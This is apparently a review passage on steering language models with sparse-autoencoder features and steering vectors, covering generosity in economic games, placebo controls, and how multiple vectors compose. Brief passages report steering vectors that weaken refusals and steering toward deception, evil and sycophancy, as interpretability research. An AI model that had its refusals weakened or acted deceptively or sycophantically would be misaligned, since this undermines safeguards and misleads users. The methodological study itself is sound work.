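The score counts overlapping features more than once. Suppose two decoder directions have a cosine of 0.6 and, between the prompts, only the first feature's level changes, rising by 1. The first feature scores 1, but the second scores 0.6 even though its level hasn't changed. Some of the 2,048 features may therefore be on the list only because their directions resemble those of other features.

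### Swapping features between two runs

To find out whether the features affect the gift, Zhang and colleagues use activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. They run the game under both prompts and record the features' levels. Then they repeat the selfish run, but replace the selected features' levels with those from the generous run at the same layer and token and leave the rest unchanged. If the gift rises, changing these features is enough to reproduce some of the generous prompt's effect.

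The reverse swap puts the selfish run's feature levels into the generous run. If the gift falls, the model's generosity depended at least partly on those features. Patching doesn't require choosing a steering strength, because the model itself produced both sets of levels.

The researchers also sorted the features into two groups, borrowing a distinction from psychology between quick intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). They ran the model on 90 questions that call for quick judgements, such as whether a film review is positive, and 90 that need several steps of reasoning, such as school arithmetic. For each feature they computed

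D = (n₂ − n₁)/(n₂ + n₁)

where n₁ is the number of quick questions on which the feature was active and n₂ the number of reasoning questions. A feature that is active only on reasoning questions gets a D of 1, and one that is active only on quick questions gets −1. The researchers identified 655 System 1 and System 2 features this way, and these carry nearly the whole patching effect of the 2,048.

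Under the generous prompt, patching the System 2 features shifted the gift by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point for the System 1 features and 0.6 for random features.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that fairness may rely on representations associated with deliberation, though they warn against inferring a human-like mechanism. A simpler explanation is that many of the System 2 features are about quantities. One in layer 28, close to the output, promotes "zero" and "0", and one in layer 23 promotes "split" and "50". The System 1 examples include features that promote "hatred", "sadness" and "happiness". The model has to answer with a number, so a feature that promotes "0" can change the answer directly, much as the colour features did in Chojnacki's game.

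The small effect of random features is reassuring, but it depends on how the researchers sampled them. A feature drawn from the whole dictionary of a TopK autoencoder would usually be zero in both runs, so replacing its value in one run with its value from the other would change nothing. A stricter control would use features whose activations differ between the two prompts as much as the selected features' do, but for reasons unrelated to generosity.

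### Steering a neutral player

Patching only tests the model when the prompt has already told it to be generous or selfish. Zhang and colleagues therefore also steered it under a neutral prompt, "You are a decision maker". At each layer they added

α(Δf₁d₁ + Δf₂d₂ + … )

where Δfᵢ is the level of feature i under the generous prompt minus its level under the selfish one, and the sum covers the features selected at that layer.

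Adding the difference between the prompts at every layer with a strength of 1 can change the residual stream by much more than that difference, because the stream carries each addition forward. If a difference appears at layer 10 and persists until layer 20, adding it again at every layer puts up to eleven copies into the stream, unless later layers remove some of them. Patching doesn't accumulate this way, because it sets the features to a recorded level instead of adding to their current level.

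The researchers then used the same vector in other games. As described earlier, it raised the amount in the Trust game from 16.4% of the stake to 43.2%, and reversing it lowered the amount to 2.8%. The paper reports that the vector also transferred to the Ultimatum game and to a Public Goods game in which four players have $20 each and get back 50 cents for every dollar they contribute.

The vector can't work only by promoting "50", because that isn't a valid answer in the Public Goods game. But it may still make larger numbers more likely, as a contrastive vector can. The model's answer in all of these games is the amount to give, send or contribute, except when it plays the responder in the Ultimatum game, so asking for the amount to keep would be a useful check.

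The Trust game result is ambiguous for another reason. Sending money is profitable if the other player returns more than a third of the tripled amount, so the steered model may have become more altruistic, more optimistic about its partner or more willing to take risks.

### What a placebo question can detect

A placebo test in a steering study applies the vector to a task it shouldn't affect. Zhang and colleagues use three questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which people often get wrong because an incorrect answer comes to mind first. In one, a bat and a ball cost $12 together, and the bat costs $10 more than the ball. The ball costs $1, but the tempting answer is $2.

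These questions require a number but involve no other person, so a vector that changes the answers may be acting on numbers rather than generosity. They are a useful addition to a coherence score, which wouldn't reveal a bias towards larger numbers.

However, stable answers would be weaker evidence than they appear, because steering changes an answer less easily when the model already gives it a high probability. If steering multiplies the odds of a competing answer by 20, an answer with a probability of 30% rises to about 90%, but one with a probability of 0.1% rises only to about 2%. The vector could therefore have the same effect on numbers in both tasks, yet change the gift a great deal and hardly change the price of the ball.

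A more sensitive placebo would be a numerical question that the model can't answer confidently, such as a request for any number from 0 to 100. If the steered model also chose larger numbers in response to that question, much of its apparent generosity could be a preference for large numbers.

### A sum of features is not an altruism feature

Zhang and colleagues' vector is a weighted sum of hundreds of decoder directions. Its success shows that the features together affect giving, but any one of them might do nothing alone. In this respect the vector is closer to a contrastive vector than to one of Chojnacki's single features. As in sparse activation steering, keeping every feature would give nearly the plain contrastive vector, δ.

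A sum of features chosen to match δ will resemble δ somewhat even if the individual features are meaningless. If 2,048 features were spread evenly over the model's 32 layers, each layer would have 64. The 64 best-aligned of 262,000 random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would each have a cosine of only about 0.06 with δ, but their weighted sum would have a cosine of about 0.44. The real features had to pass stricter tests, including consistency across the eight variations, but a good match between the sum and δ is still poor evidence about any single feature.

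A feature's rank isn't a reliable guide to its importance. In one example from *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), a selection method ranked 39 features for a task. Setting the top feature to zero barely changed the probability of the word "Turkish". Setting the 23rd feature to zero raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403, although it changed the activation only a quarter as much as zeroing the top feature did.

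Patching the features one at a time would show whether a few of them account for most of their effect on the model's generosity. A second test would remove each feature in turn from the full set, although two similar features might each seem unnecessary while the other was present. If one feature had a large effect in both tests, it would be a reasonable candidate for an altruism feature, and researchers could check whether it works in new games. If the effect shrank gradually as they removed more features, the model's generosity would seem to depend on many of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't mapped how the features combine or compete in later layers.

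### Larger and newer models

Chojnacki and Zhang and colleagues steered models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, but some researchers have begun to use SAE features with larger ones. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) uses an SAE that the interpretability company Goodfire made for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Goodfire had Claude label the features and excluded 3.5% of them as socially harmful, which left 65,536. This filter could matter for work on cooperation because it may have removed features for deceiving or exploiting a partner, and researchers can't subtract a feature that isn't in the published dictionary.

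SAE features can also help researchers monitor agents. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* applies ready-made SAEs to training runs in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. The method groups features to form hypotheses about how training changes the agents, and found patterns such as role-playing and switching between languages. A group of features can be useful even if none of them matches a concept on its own.

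Newer models may also be harder to steer towards cooperation. *CoopEval*, a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, reports that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, whether or not they reason first. Llama 3 8B defected much less consistently in Chojnacki's game, cooperating about 30% of the time without steering. Steering strong enough to raise that rate to 90% might barely affect a model that almost never cooperates, just as it might barely change a confident answer to a placebo question.

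## What it means for two steering vectors to compose

A player may need to care about its partner and also expect the partner to cooperate before it will cooperate itself, which is a reason to steer with two vectors at once. Sun and Zhang built vectors for both traits in Qwen 2.5 7B and found them partly distinct, but they never added the two together. When researchers do combine vectors and report that they compose, they may mean any of three things:

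- The activation shift for the two traits together equals the sum of the separate shifts.
- The change in behaviour from both vectors equals the sum of the separate changes.
- Both target behaviours are still present when both vectors are on.

Any of these can hold while another fails, and each needs its own test.

### Do the activation shifts add?

At the layer where a researcher adds the vectors, the shifts add by construction, because h′ = h + αv₁ + βv₂. The claim only becomes interesting when the model produces the shifts itself. To test it, have the model answer the same questions under four system prompts: a neutral one, one that calls for altruism, one that calls for optimism about others, and one that calls for both. With a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₁₂ as the average activations in that order, the interaction is

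a₁₂ − a₁ − a₂ + a₀

This is zero if the shifts add. Noise will always make the measured value differ from zero, so the researcher should compute it separately on two halves of the questions. A real interaction would point in the same direction in both halves.

Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, ran a looser version of this test on personality traits. They extracted a joint direction for each pair of traits from fictional characters whose combined score on the two traits was high, then found the weighted sum of the single-trait directions closest to it. These sums fitted much better than sums of unrelated traits, but usually left a substantial part of the joint direction unexplained. Because the weights are fitted, a sum can also fit well when one weight is close to zero and the joint direction is mostly that of a single trait. They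 didn't test whether steering with the fitted sum changes behaviour in the same way as steering with the joint direction.

The comparison with unrelated traits matters because a high similarity score can be weak evidence that vectors compose. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) predicted the average vector for sentences with an unseen combination of concepts by adding vectors for the individual concepts. For Llama 2 7B, the cosine between the predicted and actual vectors was 0.94, and it was still 0.82 when the concept labels were shuffled. For an untrained copy of BERT, an older language model, it was 0.988 with either the correct or the shuffled labels.

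An interaction in the activations may have no effect on behaviour. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences about an event that runs from a date in January to the same date in March. The model had to complete a second period of the same length starting in May, so the answer was July. They varied the three months and split every activation exactly into an average, a part for each month alone, and parts for the interactions among them. The gap between the first two months can only appear in an interaction. When they removed the interaction between those two months at around layer 15, accuracy fell sharply. The interactions between the other two pairs of months were just as orderly, but removing them made almost no difference.

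### Adding effects and keeping both behaviours

To test whether the effects of two vectors add, a researcher has to measure behaviour without steering, with each vector alone, and with both, then compare the joint change with the sum of the separate changes. Many studies check only that both behaviours still appear when the vectors are combined. For example, in *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) count high scores for both extraversion and agreeableness as confirmation that an "outgoing" vector and a "compassionate" vector compose.

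*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) sets exact rules for this kind of test and applies them to Qwen3 8B. A judge model scores each trait from 0 to 100, first with only that trait's vector applied and then with both vectors. A pair is "constructive" if both traits score at least 50 under both vectors and neither falls by more than 20 points from its single-vector score. It is "destructive" if both fall by more than 20 points, and "dominant" if one stays at 50 or above while the other falls by more than 20.

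Two invented cases show how far these labels can depart from additivity. In the first, two traits both score 20 without steering, and each vector raises its own trait to 80 without changing the other. If both traits score 65 when the vectors are combined, the pair is constructive, although each trait is 15 points below the additive prediction of 80. In the second, both traits start at 30, and each vector raises its own trait to 70 but lowers the other to 5. The additive prediction for each trait is 30 + 40 − 25 = 45. If both traits do score 45, the effects add perfectly, but the pair is destructive because each trait scores 25 points lower than with its own vector alone.

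These rules also count a trait as present if the unsteered model already shows it, even when its vector does nothing. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi et al., 2026) avoids this by measuring improvement over the unsteered model. If two traits improve by Δ₁ and Δ₂, the score is √(Δ₁Δ₂), and it is negative if either trait fails to improve. Improvements of 4 and 1 give a score of 2, while 2.5 and 2.5 give 2.5, so balanced improvements score higher for the same total. The score still doesn't compare the joint result with what each vector did alone.

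A developer may only need to keep both behaviours, but even this can be hard. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that applying two vectors at once reduced trait expression by at least 15% with every method tested.

### Projection and length

Some of what looks like interference between vectors is plain geometry. Take two vectors of length 1 with cosine c and add each at a strength of 4. The push along the first vector, meaning the component of the sum in its direction, is

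v₁ · (4v₁ + 4v₂) = 4 + 4c

and the length of the sum is

√(4² + 4² + 2 × 4 × 4 × c) = 4√(2 + 2c)

The last two columns of the table show what happens if the researcher lowers both strengths until the sum is at most as long as a single vector at strength 4.

| Cosine | Push along each vector | Length of the sum | Strength that gives a length of 4 | Push along each vector at that strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
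| 0.5 | 6 | 6.9 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 4 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

With a cosine of 0.5, each behaviour gets 1.5 times the push it would get from its own vector alone, and with a cosine of −0.5 it gets half. A stronger effect from the combined vectors therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the traits reinforce each other. Ghasemi and colleagues found cosines nearly this large at layer 14 of Llama 3.2 3B, with −0.45 between the vectors for a concise and an expert tone and 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic tone.

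Differences in length also complicate composition. At layer 7 of the same model, one trait vector was as much as 2.8 times as long as another. When two vectors with that length ratio are added at the same strength, their sum has a negative component along the shorter one if their cosine is below −0.36.

The 4c in the first equation is the second vector's contribution along the first. The second vector contributes the same amount when used alone, so this overlap is not an interaction. If behaviour changed in proportion to the push, the joint effect would equal the sum of the separate effects at any cosine. But a researcher who measured only the altruism vector's effect on giving and the expectation vector's effect on predictions would miss each vector's effect on the other outcome, and would mistake these side effects for an interaction when both vectors were on. Each vector therefore needs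 to be tested on every outcome.

The cosine between two vectors is also only a hint about side effects, as Garg and colleagues' "cat" and "happy" example showed. The vectors truly interact only if some step in the later layers doesn't respond in proportion to its input, such as a threshold or the rescaling that most models apply to an activation before each layer processes it. Interaction is more likely when the sum of the vectors is longer, because it moves the activation further from its normal range.

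### Percentage points and log-odds

Whether two effects add can depend on the scale used to measure them. In an invented example, a model cooperates in 60% of games without steering, 85% with either vector alone and 95% with both. Each vector alone adds 25 percentage points, so the additive prediction is 110%. The result is 15 points below that prediction, but a cooperation rate can't exceed 100%.

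The odds of cooperating are the probability of cooperating divided by the probability of defecting. They are 1.5 without steering and 5.67 with either vector, so each vector multiplies them by 3.78. Applying that factor twice gives odds of 1.5 × 3.78² = 21.4, or a probability of 95.5%. On the log-odds scale, where multiplication becomes addition, the two effects add almost exactly, with an interaction of −0.12 compared with 1.33 for each vector's own effect.

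Log-odds suit language models because the log-odds between two tokens are the difference between the scores the model gives them. If each steering vector changes that difference by a fixed amount, two vectors together change it by the sum. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives this behaviour in a simplified model, where steering multiplies each token's probability by a factor exponential in the strength, and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1.

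Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that log-odds also work well in a real model. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct up to 128 sample answers from a persona such as a narcissist, and steered it with a contrastive vector for the same persona. The log-odds of an answer that matched the persona closely followed

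log-odds = am + b + γNᵏ

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of sample answers, and a, b, γ and k are fitted constants. The two influences simply add. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The pattern held only up to a strength of about 3 for some personas and 1.5 for others, and Bigelow and colleagues combined a vector with examples rather than with another vector.

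Log-odds can still mislead if the researcher averages over different games first. Suppose a model cooperates 10% of the time in one game and 90% in another, and each of two vectors multiplies the odds of cooperation by 9 in both games. With one vector the rates are 50% and 98.8%, and with both they are 90% and 99.9%. The effects add in log-odds within each game. But the average rate over the two games is 50% with no vector, 74.4% with one and 94.9% with both, whereas adding the effects in log-odds calculated from the first two averages would predict only 89.4% with both. The apparent synergy comes from the averaging, so the researcher should compute the interaction for each game and then average.

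Amounts of money and judge scores have no equally natural scale, and they have ceilings. Feng and colleagues report a dependability score of 93.5 out of 100 without steering and 93.7 with it, which leaves little room for a second vector to raise the score. It's best to pick steering strengths that keep the predicted joint result away from the limits.

If a model cooperates 60% of the time without steering, 85% with either vector alone and 70% with both, then the second vector raises cooperation when applied alone but lowers it when the first is already applied. Rescaling the percentages can't remove an interaction like this. On any scale that keeps them in the same order, the two effects still have opposite signs, so the combined effect of the vectors can't equal the sum of their separate effects.

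### An experiment with two cooperative traits

A sound test of the altruism and expectation vectors needs four conditions: no steering, altruism alone, expectation alone, and both. With L for the log-odds of cooperating and subscripts as before, the interaction is

I = L₁₂ − L₁ − L₂ + L₀

Before combining the vectors, the researcher should check that the altruism vector raises gifts in the Dictator game and that the expectation vector raises the model's prediction of how often its partner will cooperate. Repeating both checks with both vectors on shows whether the two effects coexist. The researcher should also test each vector alone in the game being studied, because the vector that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used in the Prisoner's Dilemma gave no gradual control in the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

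Testing four strengths of each vector, including zero, gives 16 combinations and shows at what strengths an interaction begins. An interaction that grows steadily from low strengths is more informative than one that appears only when both strengths are at their highest, because the latter probably means that the model is breaking down or has reached a ceiling. The grid also shows the effect of doubling the altruism vector alone, which matters if the two vectors overlap and adding the expectation vector is partly like adding more of the altruism vector.

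Experiments should run the joint condition twice, once with both vectors at their original strengths and once with their sum scaled to the length of a single vector. At the original strengths, the sum is longer than a single vector unless the two vectors strongly oppose each other, so it may do more general damage. Matching the length weakens the push towards each trait, as the table above shows, so the scaled result should be compared with single vectors at the same reduced strengths.

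Random vectors can show whether the second vector's meaning matters. An ordinary random vector is a poor substitute because it would be almost perpendicular to the altruism vector, while the expectation vector may not be. A fairer replacement has the same cosine c with the altruism vector v₁:

r′ = cv₁ + √(1 − c²)r

where r is a random vector of length 1 at a right angle to v₁. With 19 such replacements, the expectation vector would have the largest interaction of the 20 by luck only one time in 20.

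The actions should have neutral names that swap roles in half of the games, as suggested earlier for Circle and Square, and their order in the prompt should vary too. Otherwise the experiment might only measure how the two vectors' effects on the probability of one word combine.

Researchers should score choices separately from wording, as Sun and Zhang's forgiveness results showed. A judge that read the whole answer could report that two vectors compose when only their effects on tone do. A fixed rule can extract the move, and a judge can rate the explanation for coherence. Researchers should also count unusable answers as a separate outcome and report the number in each condition. If 30% of answers are unusable with both vectors and almost none with either alone, it is not fair to compare the remaining 70% with the single-vector answers. Zai and colleagues discard any strength at which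 fewer than 80% of runs produce a complete set of answers, and the same cutoff would work here.

The experiment also needs many games. The variance of a log-odds estimate from n games with cooperation rate p is roughly 1/(np(1 − p)). With 1,000 games per condition and the invented rates of 60%, 85%, 85% and 95%, the standard error of I is about 0.20, so an interaction of −0.12 would be indistinguishable from zero. Reading the probabilities of "Circle" and "Square" directly avoids this sampling noise. But the researcher should also let the model play, since Ferraz and colleagues found shifts in such preferences without a clear change in the choices their models generated.

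### When the game itself creates the interaction

Even if the model represents the two traits separately and each vector changes only its own trait, the vectors' effects on cooperation may not add, because the value of cooperating can depend on both traits at once.

Suppose a player values each point its partner earns at w points of its own, and believes that the partner will cooperate with probability q. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a cooperator costs the player 2 points and gives the partner 3 more. Cooperating with a defector costs 1 and gives the partner 4 more. The advantage of cooperating over defecting is therefore

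q(3w − 2) + (1 − q)(4w − 1) = 4w − 1 − q − qw

The last term multiplies the two traits, so changing w alters how much q matters and vice versa, even though w and q are separate numbers.

A different kind of player cares only about partners who cooperate. For this conditional altruist, helping a defector is worth nothing, and the advantage becomes

q(3w − 2) − (1 − q) = 3qw − q − 1

The table uses invented numbers to show the advantage of cooperating when one vector raises w from 0.2 to 1 and the other raises q from 0.2 to 0.9.

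| Player | Neither vector | Altruism | Expectation | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about any partner | −0.44 | 2.60 | −1.28 | 1.20 | −0.56 |
| Cares only about cooperators | −1.08 | −0.60 | −1.36 | 0.80 | 1.68 |

The conditional altruist prefers cooperation only when both vectors are on, which would look like strong synergy. For the player who cares about any partner, the altruism vector alone is enough to make cooperation preferable, and expecting cooperation makes defecting more tempting. The interactions have opposite signs even though the vectors make the same changes to both players. Switching to log-odds wouldn't remove the interactions, because if the log-odds of cooperating rise in proportion to the advantage, they also contain the product of w and q.

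Real models could resemble either player. The larger models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested cooperated with one another but defected against a defector. This behavior fits the conditional altruist better, though a purely selfish player in a long repeated game might do the same.

A small change to the payoffs can help tell these cases apart. If a lone defector gets 4 points instead of 5, cooperating gives the player 1 point less than defecting and the partner 3 points more, whatever the partner does. For a player who cares about any partner, the advantage of cooperating is then 3w − 1. This doesn't depend on what the player expects the partner to do, so the two vectors shouldn't interact. For the conditional altruist, the advantage is 3qw − 1, and the interaction remains as large as before.

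The Dictator game goes further because the other player has no move to predict. A researcher could add the expectation vector there and check whether the altruism vector still raises gifts by the same amount. If the increase changes, the payoffs can't explain the difference, so the cause must lie in the vectors or in how the model processes them.

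## Experiments that combine several steering vectors

Early attempts to combine steering vectors had mixed results. In 2024, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots summed vectors for several abstract, safety-related concepts and injected the sum, with little success. Stolfo and colleagues (2025) got a model to follow two instructions at once by injecting each vector at a different layer, but only as a side experiment on one model and a small set of prompts. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, point out that neither study traced its result to a cause. The studies steered different concepts as well as injecting the vectors differently, so we can't tell whether using separate layers explains the better result.

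More recent studies compare several ways of combining vectors in the same model, and some replace plain addition with something else.

### Thirty-six writing styles

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown used the persona recipe to build vectors for 36 writing styles, such as rhyming lines, emojis and a formal tone, in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They first looked for the layer (16 or 20) and strength at which each vector expressed its style most strongly while average coherence stayed at 75 out of 100 or above. Then they combined pairs of vectors in four ways:

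- **Orthogonalised sum:** remove the second vector's component along the first, then add both at their own strengths.
- **Separate layers:** add each vector at its own best layer. If both have the same best layer, move one of them down by a layer.
- **Tuned mean:** multiply each vector by its own strength and take the average.
- **Unit norm:** scale both vectors to length 1, take the average, and multiply it by one shared strength.

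The table shows the average score for the two styles, the change from the score with a single vector, and coherence, all on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Qwen: style | Qwen: change | Qwen: coherence | Llama: style | Llama: change | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised sum | 46.8 | −28.5 | 36.8 | 56.5 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Separate layers | 49.9 | −26.6 | 40.5 | 53.0 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
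| Tuned mean | 45.4 | −29.9 | 47.9 | 52.3 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | 36.5 | −40.1 | 97.0 | 46.2 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | 56.4 | −20.1 | 75.9 | 49.2 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

The drop of "at least 15%" in the paper's summary is measured in points on this scale. Relative to the single-vector scores, the drops range from about 22% to about 52%. The ranking of the first three methods means little, because their style scores have standard errors of three to four points and the methods are identical when the two vectors have different best layers.

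These drops could occur even if the styles don't conflict. The orthogonalised sum and separate layers keep the vectors at or near full strength, and each vector was already about as strong as the model could take before its text became incoherent. Adding a second vector was therefore likely to make the text incoherent, as the coherence scores suggest it did, and incoherent text expresses most styles badly.

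The other methods push less. The tuned mean halves each vector's strength. For the unit-norm method, the researchers set the shared strength to twice the average length of the vectors at that layer, so each vector in a pair gets a push of one average length. That is a strength of about 1, the bottom of the 1-to-5 range where they began their search for single vectors. The experiments compare these combinations with single vectors at their best strengths, so they don't separate the effect of a weaker push from interference between the vectors.

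The same problem affects the results for larger combinations. The models wrote emails and summaries with up to four vectors. Style expression fell with every method as vectors were added, and with four vectors most methods scored zero or less on a scale from −2 to 2. But the unit-norm texts became more coherent. Averaging explains both changes. If n vectors of length 1 are perpendicular, their average has length 1/√n, and each vector contributes a push of only 1/n. In Qwen at layer 20, where the shared strength was 58, going from two vectors to four cuts each push from 29 to 14.5 and the total length from 41 to 29.

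Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising the shared strength as more vectors are added, but this helps only until the text becomes incoherent. If the text stays coherent up to a total push of length L, then n perpendicular vectors of equal strength can each add a push of at most L/√n. With four vectors, each can be at most half as strong as a single vector used alone, even if they don't interfere with each other.

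### A separate layer for each vector

Kang and colleagues tested the separate-layer approach on larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen 2.5 14B and 32B. One set of vectors made the models answer English questions in one of nine other languages, another vector made them concise, and a third kind weakened refusals. They tried each vector alone at four layers and five strengths, kept the settings that worked well, and then applied the vectors together. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, they added the language vector at layer 6 and the conciseness vector at layer 14.

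The score for each combination was a harmonic mean. For language with conciseness, it combined the share of answers in the right language, the reduction in length, and the relevance of the answers as judged by Qwen3 8B. This combination generally scored below a prompt that asked for a brief answer in the target language. It worked worst in Llama 3.1 8B and best in Qwen 2.5 14B, and its scores varied more across languages than those of the other pair that included language. That other pair beat prompting on average in all four models, as did all three attributes together.

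Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that simple addition can work if each vector has its own layer. Beating a prompt is good evidence that the combined vectors can be effective, but it doesn't show that they don't change each other's effects. Prompting is a weak baseline for any combination that includes the third attribute, because developers train chat models to keep refusing when a prompt asks them not to. Two vectors in such a combination could each lose half their effect and still beat the prompt.

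The paper's appendix compares the combination with each vector alone, which is a better test, but the harmonic mean can fall even when neither vector interferes with the other. Suppose a language vector alone scores 0.9 for language and 0.9 for relevance, which gives a harmonic mean of 0.9. If adding the conciseness vector shortens the answers by 60% and changes nothing else, the harmonic mean of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 is 0.77.

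Measuring length in tokens may add to the problem. If the original English answer has 200 tokens and a concise English one has 50, the reduction is 75%. If the concise answer is then translated into a language that needs twice as many tokens, it has 100, and the reduction from the original is only 50%. This could explain some of the variation between languages, but it can't explain why steering did worse than prompting, because it would affect prompted answers in the same way.

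Adding the vectors at separate layers didn't keep the text coherent in the writing-style experiments, where coherence was 40.5 in Qwen and 47.7 in Llama. The vectors there were at most four layers apart, compared with eight in Kang and colleagues' smallest model and 20 in Llama 3.1 70B. Greater distance might help, but language and conciseness may also be easier to combine than two writing styles. Varying the distance between the same pair of vectors would show whether distance matters.

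### Do perpendicular vectors combine better?

Kang and colleagues conjecture that vectors combine well when they are close to perpendicular. The cosines between their three kinds of vector were near zero at all depths, except for a slight positive cosine between language and conciseness in the later layers. That pair also combined less successfully than the other pair they tested, so they suggest that cosine similarity may predict how well vectors compose.

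The three pairs of attributes have almost the same cosine, so they provide little evidence about its effect. The two pairs the researchers steered also differ in the behaviour, in how it was measured, and in how well prompting works, and any of these differences could explain why one pair did worse.

The cosines also don't describe the vectors as the researchers used them. The overlap between language and conciseness appears late in the models, but the researchers steered in the first half. Each cosine compares two vectors at the same layer, but the researchers injected them at different layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the conciseness vector enters at layer 14, after the model has processed the language vector's effect for eight layers. It would be more relevant to measure the angle between the conciseness vector and the change that the language vector has caused by layer 14.

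In the appendix, Kang and colleagues look for the same pattern among individual languages. In Qwen 2.5 32B, adding the refusal vector lowered the score only for German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors had the highest late-layer cosines with it. If two of nine languages get worse, they will be the two with the highest cosines by chance one time in 36. But four models and two pairings with language give eight comparisons in which such a match could appear. If two languages had got worse in each, the probability of at least one chance match would be about one in five. Kang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say the relationship isn't perfect.

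The orthogonalised sum in the writing-style experiments tests the idea more directly because it makes two vectors exactly perpendicular before adding them. It lost 28.5 points in Qwen and 15.7 in Llama, about as much as the methods that left the overlap in place. The method changes nothing for pairs with different best layers, which weakens the test, but the losses still show that making the vectors perpendicular wasn't enough to preserve both styles.

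It's also not obvious that removing the overlap should help. Take two vectors of length 1 with cosine c. Adding them at a strength of 1 gives a push of 1 + c along each. If we first remove the second vector's component along the first, the push along the first is exactly 1, while the push along the second is

v₂ · (v₁ + v₂ − cv₁) = 1 + c − c²

When two steering vectors have a cosine of −0.45, adding them gives each behaviour a push of 0.55. Orthogonalising the second vector against the first before adding them raises the first behaviour's push to 1 and lowers the second's to 0.35. The researcher's ordering of the behaviours therefore determines which one gets the stronger push.

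Cosines may be more useful as a warning when they are far from zero. Most pairs of the 13 personality vectors that Ghasemi and colleagues compared were nearly perpendicular, so a small cosine alone isn't enough to identify the pairs that will compose. They also found that two vectors for conversational tone could be almost perpendicular at one depth and strongly opposed at another, so the angle between two behaviours can depend on depth.

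### Rotating activations instead of adding vectors

Ghasemi and colleagues designed ORBIT for vectors that overlap or oppose each other. It rotates part of the activation, which keeps the activation's length the same however many behaviours are involved. It works like this:

1. For each trait, take the contrastive vector and a second direction, along which the differences between the training pairs vary most. Together, the directions for all the traits define a small subspace.
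2. Split each activation into the part inside this subspace and the rest, and leave the rest unchanged.
3. Measure the activation's component along each contrastive vector. If it is positive, the trait needs no correction. If it is negative, use its size as the trait's weight.
4. Add up the contrastive directions with these weights, and rotate the inside part until it points along the sum.

Suppose the directions for two traits are perpendicular and the inside part of an activation is (−3, −1). With weights of 3 and 1, the target direction is (3, 1). This vector has the same length as the inside part, so the rotation turns (−3, −1) into exactly (3, 1). If both components had been positive, ORBIT would have left the activation unchanged.

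An optional boost then steers further towards any trait with a negative component. ORBIT repeats the procedure at two points in every layer, while the plain addition that Ghasemi and colleagues compare it with acts at a single layer.

The tests covered five conversational tones and five personality traits: deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy. The next table shows the personality results, averaged over all individual traits and all pairs of traits. GPT-4o-mini scored each trait from 0 to 10.

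| Model | Traits steered | Unsteered | Plain addition | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 1.43 | 2.69 | 3.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | 1.76 | 2.50 | 4.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | 1.29 | 2.89 | 3.48 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2 | 1.66 | 1.69 | 3.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 1.40 | 2.20 | 2.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 1.69 | 2.27 | 3.36 |

The clearest evidence in the table that ORBIT helps with composition comes from Qwen, where plain addition worked fairly well for one trait but had almost no effect for two, while ORBIT did well at both. In Llama 3.2 3B, ORBIT led addition by 1.3 points for single traits and 1.5 for pairs, so most of its lead does not come from combining vectors. The differences were smaller for conversational tones. With three tones at once, ORBIT was slightly behind plain addition in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

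Scores for one trait and for two aren't directly comparable. Without steering, the average score rises with the number of traits in every model. For tones in Llama 3.2 3B, it rose from 3.80 to 5.06. Each trait appears equally often among the single traits and among the pairs, so the unsteered average should be the same for both. GPT-4o-mini may give higher scores when it rates several traits in the same answer. We can use these scores to compare two methods at the same number of traits, but not to work out how much of each trait is lost when a second is added.

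Most of ORBIT's effect seems to come from the boost, although Ghasemi and colleagues attribute it to rotating within a joint subspace. They varied the size of the boost for all pairs of personality traits in Qwen 2.5 7B. The unsteered model scored 2.13, rotation without a boost scored 2.43, and rotation with the standard boost scored 3.51, so the boost accounts for about four fifths of the improvement. Unlike ordinary steering, it pushes each token only as much as needed, which may be a large part of why ORBIT works.

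One experiment used ORBIT to steer Llama 3.2 3B toward both a concise and an expert tone, whose vectors clearly oppose each other. Conciseness rose from 5.75 to 6.38 and expertise from 7.50 to 7.69. Steering toward both empathy and sycophancy produced much larger gains, with empathy rising from 6.75 to 8.75 and sycophancy from 1.94 to 3.44.

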